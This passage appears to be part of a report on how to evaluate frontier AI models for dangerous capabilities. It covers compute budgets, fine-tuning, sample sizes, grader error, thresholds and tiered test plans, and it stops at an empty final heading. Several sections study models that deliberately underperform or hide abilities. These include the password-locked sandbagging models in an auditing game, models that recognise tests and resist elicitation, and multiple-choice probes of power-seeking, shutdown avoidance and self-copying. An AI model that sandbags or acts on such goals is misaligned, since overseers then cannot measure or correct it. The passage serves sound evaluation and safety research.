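An attacker can usually try more than once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI let six models submit new answers after their first one, and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. Scores rose on all five benchmarks in the experiment, from a gain of 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told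 whether its answers were correct, and 9.3 points when it was not.

Whether a tester should give such feedback depends on what the attacker can check. A hacker finds out at once whether a password works, but a beginner with a faulty laboratory protocol may not discover the fault for weeks. The scoring rule should also depend on what the attacker can check, because one correct answer among ten is of little use to someone who cannot tell which it is.

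Testers also have to choose between one long run and several shorter ones. Splitting the same token budget into ten runs raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with the split budget. If a task needs a long chain of actions, short runs may all end before the model makes much progress. With too few attempts, a tester may see a model fail one run and pass the next under identical conditions.

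### Computing budget

A larger token budget helps much more on some tasks than on others. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average. Hacking seems more like FrontierMath, since all ten models that attempted AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

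AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At $10 a run, running each of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550, which is small for a large developer. But each doubling of the budget raises success by roughly the same amount, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last.

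A low token limit understates a model's ability most on the longest tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent typically uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model completed the 20-hour attack on The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the most capable models' estimated time horizon for hacking, at an 80% success rate, from about two hours to about 14 hours.

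Newer models generally make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed token limit may hide more of each new generation's ability. It also makes progress look slower. For models from the past year, AISI's estimated trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The usual sign that the limit is too low is a run that reaches it while the agent is still making progress.

### Training on the task

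Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, can bring out abilities that prompts do not. METR's 2024 guidance called for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. Testers can also train the model on the dangerous task or a proxy for it. They need a way to train the model, which outside testers often lack, and examples of correct work, which may be hazardous.

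Training does not always draw out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can't train a model on an attack nobody has discovered. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* adds that a model may do better with its own strategy than by imitating a human demonstration. A tester who has neglected training may see nothing unusual in the results, because an ability that wasn't drawn out looks the same as one the model lacks. The best measurements of what training adds come from experiments with models that researchers had taught to hide an ability.

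### Models that hide an ability

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might do this to avoid restrictions, or because someone trained it to. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability from holding back on safety work, such as checking code for flaws. Only the first directly affects a capability test. The UK AI Security Institute found in its trends report, which covers results up to 2025, that models could sometimes underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

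*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested ways to find and remove such behaviour. One team trained five models, and a second team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how each model had been trained. Two, Cedar and Oak, imitated a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The password let the researchers confirm that the hidden abilities were still there. The other three models were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages, that could arouse suspicion.

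The investigators spent 160 person-hours without training the models and classified only one of the five correctly. They were suspicious of all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. After 80 more hours, in which they could train the models, they had two right. The researchers also tried some of the methods again after the game:

| Method | Result |
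|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, but made harmless models look suspicious |
| Changing the prompt | Improved some harmless models more than Cedar |
| Looking for signs of deception in the model's internal activity | Pointed to Cedar, but failed on Oak and raised false alarms |
| Training the model not to refuse | Recovered nothing |
| Training on a different task | Recovered much of Cedar's ability, but is unreliable against a model that underperforms on only one kind of task |
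| Training on one correct example of the same task | Recovered the full hidden ability of both models |

During the game, the investigators ran out of time to train Oak on hacking puzzles, so they did not see its full ability. When the researchers trained Oak on the puzzles afterwards, its score rose by about 35 points.

The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain went beyond the ability that the password revealed, and some of it may have been new learning. Harmless models improved too, including one that gained 10 points on difficult science questions. An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. The cause of the improvement matters less to a tester who only wants to know what the model can do, because an attacker with the same training could obtain the higher score either way.

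Testers should check that the gain from training carries over to tasks that the training example does not solve. After training on a single game of noughts and crosses, most models won or drew nearly every time, but their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves from the example.

These results are encouraging about training, but they only partly apply to frontier models. Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one a model hides for its own reasons. Both sandbaggers came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike much dangerous work. However, detection may have been unusually hard because the models did not have to reason about when to underperform. A frontier model that did so might reveal its plan in its written reasoning or adapt to resist elicitation.

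If a model's score barely changes after training on correct examples of a task, a tester has some evidence against a simple form of sandbagging on that task. This is weak evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested and actively resists training. The study used only ten models across the practice and main games, and one team of investigators, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

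### When to stop

Testers can always try another prompt or pay for another run, so they need to decide in advance when they will stop. A workable rule has three steps:

1. Before testing, fix a budget that matches the actor in the threat model, including money, time, skill and access to training.
2. Run the model at several budgets up to that limit, and plot its score against the budget.
3. Report the whole curve and whether it has flattened by the end.

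The extortion group from the earlier example has $10,000. If it spent half of this on tokens, it could afford about 500 runs at AISI's average cost of $10, or about 30 at $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy network. A tester who stopped after five $10 runs would only be testing what a group with $50 to spend on tokens could do.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives a simple measure of whether a curve has flattened. If *y*(*B*) is the score at the largest budget *B*, the remaining growth is

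[*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The study calls growth weak if it is below one point. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. The growth is 3/0.301, or about 10 points, so the curve is still rising and the 43% is only a lower bound.

This is a strict standard. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, a curve counts as flat only if at most one of the 355 runs first succeeded in the second half of its budget. One or two lucky runs can change the result, so testers should report the amount of growth as well as whether it passed the cut-off.

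A flat curve also doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because it shows only what more tokens add with that scaffold. On the Standard harness, Astra's gains on ARC-AGI-3 shrank from 16 points between medium and high effort to three between extra high and maximum. The model reached nearly 99% on the other harness, but a tester who saw only the Standard results could have inferred a ceiling not far above 63%. Testers should therefore plot the curve for more than one scaffold and check whether time limits or other restrictions flattened it.

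Irregular, which worked with AISI on its token study, suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 2 of 100 runs succeed with a budget of $2 per run, 30 with $10 and 36 with $40, the cost per success is $100, $33 and $111 respectively. A criminal who wants many victims would stop each run at about $10, while a spy agency with one target might pay for the longer runs. The lowest cost per success is therefore useful for estimating the scale of an attack, but a tester who wants to rule out an attack needs to test beyond the budget that produces it.

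If the curve is still rising at the actor's budget, the tester can give the score as an estimate for that actor today, but not for later users, because the same money buys more tokens as they get cheaper. If testers could not afford to reach the actor's budget, a low score does not rule out the danger. AISI is trying to predict performance at high budgets from cheaper runs, which would help in such cases, but it has not yet succeeded.

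### Does enough effort make every model look dangerous?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there is always some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so elicitation has no natural end point. At the extreme, a tester could put the solution in the prompt, train the model on it, or have experts correct every mistake. Almost any model would then pass, and the result would reflect the help more than the model's own ability.

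The best approach is to match the elicitation effort to a specific type of actor. Google DeepMind aims for roughly as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would do, though it regards the right amount as an open question. AISI's protocol distinguishes actors by how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing power they can afford. For example, an expert should correct the model's work when the test simulates a state weapons programme, but not when it simulates a lone beginner.

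Testers can also give an older, less capable model the same prompt, scaffold and training examples. If the older model passes too, this help may explain most of the new model's success, or the test may be too easy to show danger. If only the new model passes, its own abilities probably explain the difference.

Matching works less well for the strongest actors. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state, whose skills and resources are partly secret. Testers may have better access, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or the developer publishes them. A developer that plans to publish the weights should therefore assume that attackers will have a much larger budget and do more training than if it kept control of the model.

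The reply is weakest when the model itself is the actor. A misaligned model might use abilities that no human tester has managed to bring out, so testers can't infer the limits of what it could do from the effort a human attacker would make.

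## Scoring, sample sizes and thresholds

Even after drawing out a model's full ability, testers need to know how much they can conclude from their results. A single success proves that a model can do something, but testers need far more runs to show that a model almost never does something.

### Clean results and rare events

Suppose a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs. If its true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Unless *n* is small, this limit is close to 3/*n*.

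| Runs without misbehaviour | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Even 300 clean runs are compatible with a model that misbehaves once in every 100 uses. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a test of 300 runs will miss the behaviour 99.7% of the time, but the behaviour will occur about 100 times in ten million uses. To lower the upper limit on the rate to 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 clean runs. At $10 a run, the average cost of AISI's short hacking tasks, those runs would cost $3 million.

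Few tests are close to this size. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for outside researchers who study how AI affects its users, suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests with one question and one answer, and at least 100 for complex tests with longer conversations. A model that passes every item could still have a true failure rate of 0.3% on the first kind of test and 3% on the second. That may be good enough for a common, mild harm, but not for one that would be catastrophic if it happened once.

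### Comparing two models

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether one model is better than another. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version in 6 of 10. The exact 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the newer one.

Overlapping intervals don't show whether the two versions differ, so a tester should compare the results directly. By Fisher's exact test, if both versions were equally good, chance would divide the nine successes in all 20 runs at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence of an improvement, but they don't show that the versions are equal. With 3 successes for the older version, the newer one would have needed at least 9 for the difference to be significant at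 the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version.

Comparing models on many scores produces some false differences by chance. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main alignment test, describes one model probing another in simulated scenarios and a third scoring roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. Even if two models behaved identically, a tester who compared them on all 30 scores at the 5% significance level would expect one or two significant differences. Testers can avoid this by choosing in advance the few scores that will influence the decision, or by using a stricter significance level for each score.

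### Tasks from the same family

The calculations so far assume that the runs are independent. But testers often write several tasks around the same scenario, program or trick, and a model tends to pass or fail them together. A model that can exploit a particular outdated web server, for example, will probably succeed at every task that uses it. Anthropic's alignment test has about 2,300 sessions but only about 1,150 scenarios, so it contains less information than 2,300 unrelated sessions would.

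Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. For example, a battery of 100 tasks in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, has a design effect of 3.7, so it gives about as much information as 27 independent tasks. For a model that scores 50%, the confidence interval widens from about ±10 points to ±19.

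Correlation between runs of the same task also weakens clean results. If a tester runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees no misbehaviour, the 300 runs seem to give an upper limit of 1% on the misbehaviour rate. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the limit is about 5%. If every run of a task always gave the same result, the limit would be 9.5%, the same as for 30 independent runs.

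Repeating a task is still useful for measuring how reliably the model does it, but testers who want to learn about tasks outside the battery should spend the money on new families. They can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole families at random from the battery and recalculating the score each time. This doesn't work well with only three or four families, which are too few to show how much families differ.

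### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A tester may be able to estimate the risk of a rare behaviour without running hundreds of thousands of tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour. This distinguishes a query that produces the behaviour once in 1,000 tries from one that produces it once in a billion, whereas an ordinary test with one answer per query would probably show nothing for either.

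The tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, it is much cheaper to calculate the probability from the chances the model assigns to each successive word. The forecast then has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
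3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries *n* expected in real use. The highest score should be near the point where *S* = 1/*n*, so *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Convert this score back to a probability.

For example, suppose the most effective of 100 queries works once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by three quarters. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase will do the same, so the most effective of 10,000 queries will work about 0.6% of the time (10⁻²·²⁵), and the most effective of 100,000 about 2%.

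Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared each forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

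Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched each answer for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce the key word more than half the time.

The method also worked fairly well for misaligned choices. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions about its role, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how often such instructions would lead to a misaligned answer were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

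Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too. When they used 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The forecasts depend on two strong assumptions. The test queries must be a fair sample of the queries people will send, and the ten highest scores must be extreme enough to show the trend. The first assumption is doubtful for attackers, who change their approach when it fails, and the study didn't include attackers who adapt in this way. The study also extrapolated by at most a factor of several thousand, while popular models receive billions of queries. The method is therefore most promising for misbehaviour in ordinary use, where a developer can sample from past conversations.

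For attacks, a tester can search for inputs that produce the behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find cases too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss real ones because it covers the wrong inputs.

### How far to trust a grader

Testers also have to count failures correctly, and in large tests another model usually grades the transcripts. Suppose the grader catches 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain the behaviour, the grader flags 90 of the 100 true cases and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged transcripts, or about 15%, contain the behaviour.

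A tester who simply reported the share of flagged transcripts would put the rate at 5.9% instead of 1%. If the tester knows the grader's error rates, this formula corrects the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Here the correction gives (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 1%. But when the behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. Assuming a rate of 4% would give an estimate of more than 2%, and assuming 5.85% would give zero.

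People can read the 585 flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms. The ten cases the grader missed are harder to find because they are among 9,415 unflagged transcripts, and a random sample of 300 has only about a 27% chance of containing even one. Planting known cases and counting how many the grader finds is more efficient. Researchers use deliberately misaligned models in a similar way to estimate how reliable an assessment is. This method needs enough planted cases to give a precise estimate. If a grader finds 18 of 20, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

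Overall agreement with human experts can be misleading. In this example, a program that labelled every transcript harmless would agree with perfect experts 99% of the time but miss every harmful one. Testers should report sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately. They should also report how often experts agree with one another, since a grader can't agree with all of them when they disagree.

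Some errors are systematic, so a larger sample won't remove them. Anthropic warns, according to Business Standard, that model graders may favour longer answers or models from the same company, and may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. It advises researchers to consider using a grader different from the models they are testing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* cites the similarity of Anthropic's own model judges as one reason to doubt the card's "very low" risk verdict.

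Graders are weakest on tasks that need judgement. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark that tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. According to Business Standard, the tested model's judgements matched those of experienced researchers in 60% of cases.

### What counts as a failure

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting propensity tests. Anthropic says a safety evaluation tests whether the model did the right thing in response to a particular input. A refusal rate often can't show this. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's example of suicide and self-harm, where a model that refused every question would score well but direct no one to help.

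Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In biology and cybersecurity, the company wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that could enable harm. A battery for catastrophic risks will give more weight to harmful compliance, but it still needs to measure refusals of harmless requests. Otherwise, a developer can't tell whether a new model has better judgement or just refuses more often.

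Anthropic also recommends testing long conversations, with one model playing the user and adapting to the other's replies. In one of its examples, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal the intention. Anthropic counts the whole conversation as a failure if a single reply is inappropriate.

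That rule is sensible, since one harmful answer may be all an attacker needs, but it makes failure rates rise with the length of the conversation. If each reply independently has a 2% chance of being inappropriate, 9.6% of five-reply conversations will fail. A developer who sees a 2% failure rate on single questions and 9.6% on conversations shouldn't conclude that the model has become worse. Grader errors also accumulate. A grader with a 5% false-positive rate per reply would fail about 23% of harmless five-reply conversations, so testers should check its accuracy on whole conversations as well as on single replies.

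Anthropic also recommends that technical researchers work with subject experts. It distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests that measure whether a change, such as a new safeguard, caused a difference. It advises developers to record the exact settings, because results can change with the order of the answer options or the choice between multiple-choice and open questions. Ryan reports that if a developer can do only a few things, Anthropic's priorities are to define the measure before testing, check graders against human judgement and report the uncertainty.

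### Setting a threshold before the test

To set a threshold, a developer links a score to a step in the threat model. In the earlier example, the extortion group's bottleneck was taking control of a company's network, and the group could afford about 30 attempts at $168 each. Suppose the developer wants the group to have less than an even chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold is a success rate of 2.3% per attempt, because the chance of all 30 attempts failing is then 0.977³⁰, or about 0.5.

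This threshold also determines the size of the test. The developer needs about 130 failed runs in a row to put the upper limit on the success rate below 2.3%, which would cost about $22,000. If the developer does only 12 runs and all of them fail, the upper limit is 22%, so a group with 30 attempts could still be almost certain to succeed.

Next, the developer adds a margin in case the testers have not drawn out the model's full ability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes how Meta ruled out dangerous hacking abilities based on tests with poor elicitation. The post concludes that the model wasn't dangerous, but that Meta's reasoning was wrong.

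The developer also needs a margin for progress before the next test, including better scaffolds for the same model and new versions that the developer doesn't fully test. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to take control of the network, so the developer would restrict a model with a time horizon of 20 hours. If horizons double every four months and the next full test is six months away, the horizon could grow by a factor of 2.8. The developer should then set the threshold at about 7 hours, or about 3.5 hours if better elicitation could also double the horizon.

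Publication delays call for a larger margin. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, and says this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

Instead of lowering the threshold score, a developer can use an easier rule-out test, for example by removing one of the network's defences or giving the model a password. If the model passes, the developer acts as if it might soon pass the real test. This often takes fewer resources than measuring a very low success rate.

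Large margins will produce many false alarms, so the action at an early threshold can be mild. At 3.5 hours, the developer might commit to running harder tests and not widening access until they are complete. At 20 hours, it might restrict the model to vetted users. Writing down the action in advance makes it harder for the developer to reinterpret an inconvenient result.

### The developers' thresholds

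The large developers describe most of their thresholds in words:

| Developer and field | What reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | AI doubles the pace of the company's AI progress, or the company expects it to |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity (Tier 2) | The model carries out whole operations alone, including new kinds of attack |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity (Critical) | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without guidance at each step |
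| Google, each main path to severe harm | The model has the minimal set of abilities needed for the harm |

A threshold described in words can stay useful after a benchmark is saturated, but someone still has to decide which results meet it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results show that a model is safe, even though those results often seem strong.

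In Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the expert teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. However, no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. Anthropic could have answered this in advance by naming even a rough feasibility score.

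The threshold for AI research is a doubling of its pace, but there is still a dispute over whether it can be ruled out that a model has met it. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. thezvi gives the central estimate as 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model, the factor was 2 or more. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 didn't double the pace of its research, while thezvi argues that nobody can confidently rule out a doubling from these figures. The estimate was for a newer internal model than Mythos 5.2, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close.

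The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. A developer that acts only when the evidence shows a doubling would not act on an estimate of 1.88. One that acts unless the evidence rules out a doubling would have to act, because 2 lies inside the interval. The second rule is better for irreversible harms, and a developer should choose its rule before it sees the estimate.

Anthropic's threshold also covers progress that the company expects but has not yet observed. The day after the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The update stated that Anthropic had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

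Developers can also change their thresholds. By August 2026, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons since its previous risk report. A revision may correct a mistake, but it also makes the threshold a weaker promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the company's policy as a plan it can change at any time, which leaves outsiders to rely on trust. Developers could partly address this concern by reporting each result against both the old and new thresholds.

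### From scores to estimates of harm

Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't show how much harm to expect. Some researchers try to estimate this by showing experts the hardest benchmark tasks a model can solve and asking how likely a particular attacker would be to get past the bottleneck step of an attack with the model's help. An analyst then combines their answers with figures for the other steps, the number of attempts and the damage from each successful attack.

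Suppose extortion groups make 1,000 attempts a year, have a 20% chance of completing all the steps other than network control, and cause $10 million of damage each time they succeed. Three experts see the same benchmark score and disagree about the remaining step:

| Estimated chance of taking control of the network | Successful attacks a year | Damage a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 4 | $40 million |
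| 10% | 20 | $200 million |
| 30% | 60 | $600 million |

The estimates of damage differ by a factor of 15 only because the experts disagree. All three are far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe harm. Even on the highest estimate, the groups would need more than 330,000 attempts a year to cause $200 billion of damage. Whether the model could cause severe harm therefore depends heavily on how many new attackers it would attract and how many attacks each could run, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

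Critics have good reasons to distrust the experts' numbers. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had cited in its assessment of automated AI research, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers (ones whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen) from such surveys. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

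In Active Site's laboratory trial, far fewer novices completed the central tasks than its researchers had predicted.

The scores may also be a poor starting point. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Their results are easy to compare over time and between companies, but it is unclear what they imply about the risk, and they saturate quickly. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the scores give an expert no basis for rating a more capable model as riskier.

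Statistical conversions need less judgement but cover less of the path to harm. According to thezvi, a five-point rise on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task. The doubling can't hold for tasks the model already completes more than half the time, and an average across tasks may not apply to the bottleneck step on that path.

The best argument for explicit estimates is that developers already make them implicitly when they decide that a score is acceptable. thezvi describes Anthropic's assessments of small improvements as "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. A written estimate at least lets a reviewer identify and challenge the most important assumption. Developers could also ask their experts to predict trial results before the trials finish, and give more weight to those who predict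 accurately.

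## Assembling the battery and running it safely

Developers have to fit their tests into a release schedule and keep the model contained during testing. Since the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, containment has influenced which tests developers run.

### Qualities of a good battery

Shevlane and colleagues list 11 qualities that tests for extreme risks should have, in three groups. The last column compares each one with what developers had achieved by late 2026.

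| Group | Quality | What it requires | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Threat models | Cover as many plausible paths to extreme harm as possible | Weak on paths nobody has listed |
| | Automated and human-assisted | Combine automatic tests with human judges and participants | Largely achieved, but human trials are slow |
| | Behavioural and mechanistic | Study the model's internal workings as well as its conduct | Partly achieved |
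| | Fault-finding | Search deliberately for worrying results | Largely achieved |
| | Robust to deception | Rule out that the model behaves well only to pass | Not achieved |
| | Latent abilities | Bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't show | Partly achieved |
| | Model lifecycle | Test throughout development | Improving |
| | Model and system | Test with and without tools, filters and other additions | Largely achieved |
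| Interpretable | Legible | Present some risks in a way that needs little technical knowledge | Partly achieved |
| | Wide range of difficulty | Show progress towards a danger, and leave room for stronger models | Hard to maintain, because tests saturate |
| Safe | Safe to run | Avoid unacceptable risk during the test itself | Serious failures in 2026 |

Evaluation awareness has made robustness to deception the hardest of these to achieve.

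Some of the qualities also conflict. Testers switch off safeguards to bring out latent abilities, but those safeguards would make the test safer. They reuse the same items to test throughout development, which makes a model more likely to learn them. Realistic tests are more informative, but CSIS argues that after the recent containment failures, testers should not try to reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories perfectly.

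### Three tiers of tests

Studies with experts take weeks, so a developer can't repeat them on every version of a model. It can arrange its tests in three tiers:

- *quick automated tests* on every checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during training;
- *agent tests* when a quick test reaches a level set in advance, and at fixed points in the schedule;
- *expert and human studies* when the agent tests can't rule out a danger.

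OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company combines automated "scalable evaluations" with expert-led "deep dives". It needs automated tests to keep up because it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the automated tests as proxies, some of which are rule-out tests. After running them, the company considers expert red-teaming, consultations and more expensive outside tests.

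A tiered programme fails if the quick tests miss a version that should go on to the next tier. If they catch 80% of the versions that the agent tests would flag, one in five of those versions skips the agent tests. A developer can reduce this risk by setting a low threshold for triggering the agent tests, and by also running them at fixed points even if nothing has triggered them.

The trigger worked for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that during development OpenAI began to isolate test environments, restrict the model's tools and network access, and strengthen the encryption of its weights. It did this before deciding whether the model was Critical, so the safeguards didn't have to wait for the slower tests.

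Anthropic also tests models before training is complete. For Claude Opus 4.6, it searched 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals and sandbagging. The sample included transcripts from two partly trained versions and the final one, thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Google DeepMind combines automated safety tests with manual red-teaming by specialist teams, according to Business Standard, and assesses content safety separately from advanced capabilities.

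### An illustrative plan

Suppose a developer worries that a new model could help both the extortion group from the earlier example and novices who want to make a known biological weapon. The plan below is illustrative. Its price of $168 for each network attack is the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardened range, and the other prices are assumptions.

| Tier and test | Runs | Time | Cost | Trigger | Who decides what follows |
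|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 1. Short questions and tasks | 200 tasks, 5 runs each, on 10 checkpoints, at $2 a run | 1 day per checkpoint | $20,000 | Every checkpoint | Head of testing |
| 2. Propensity scenarios | 300 scenarios, 10 runs each, at $5 | 1 week | $15,000 | Always before internal use | Safety committee |
| 2. Agent tasks | 40 tasks, 30 runs each, at $50 | 2 weeks | $60,000 | A tier 1 score reaches its set level; always before internal use | Safety committee |
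| 2. Attack on a practice network | 130 runs at $168 | 2 weeks | $22,000 | The model solves any of the hardest hacking tasks | Safety committee |
| 2. Reading transcripts | 400 transcripts at $50 | Alongside the agent tests | $20,000 | Every set of agent tests | Head of testing |
| 3. Expert red-teaming | 10 experts for 10 days, at $1,000 a day | 2 weeks | $100,000 | Tier 2 can't rule out a danger | Senior management |
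| 3. Trial in which novices plan laboratory work | 60 people at $1,500 | 6 weeks | $90,000 | Tier 1 can't rule out biological uplift | Senior management |
| 3. Outside testing | Chosen by the testers | 4 weeks | $80,000 | Every major release | Senior management |

The plan costs $407,000, of which $290,000 goes on the four tests that depend mainly on people's time. It takes about ten weeks after the last checkpoint: two for the agent tasks, two for the network attack, and six for the tier 3 studies, which can run side by side. Running the agent tasks on all ten checkpoints would cost $600,000, more than the rest of the plan combined.

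These figures leave out the work of building the tests. AISI spent five months on its hardened range, so a developer has to start long before it has a model to test.

The people who train a model should not decide whether a result is a cause for concern. At OpenAI, internal safety leaders review the safeguards and make recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). thezvi notes that, for big advances in capability, Anthropic's policy gives a veto to its chief executive, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors.

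### What to cut when time is short

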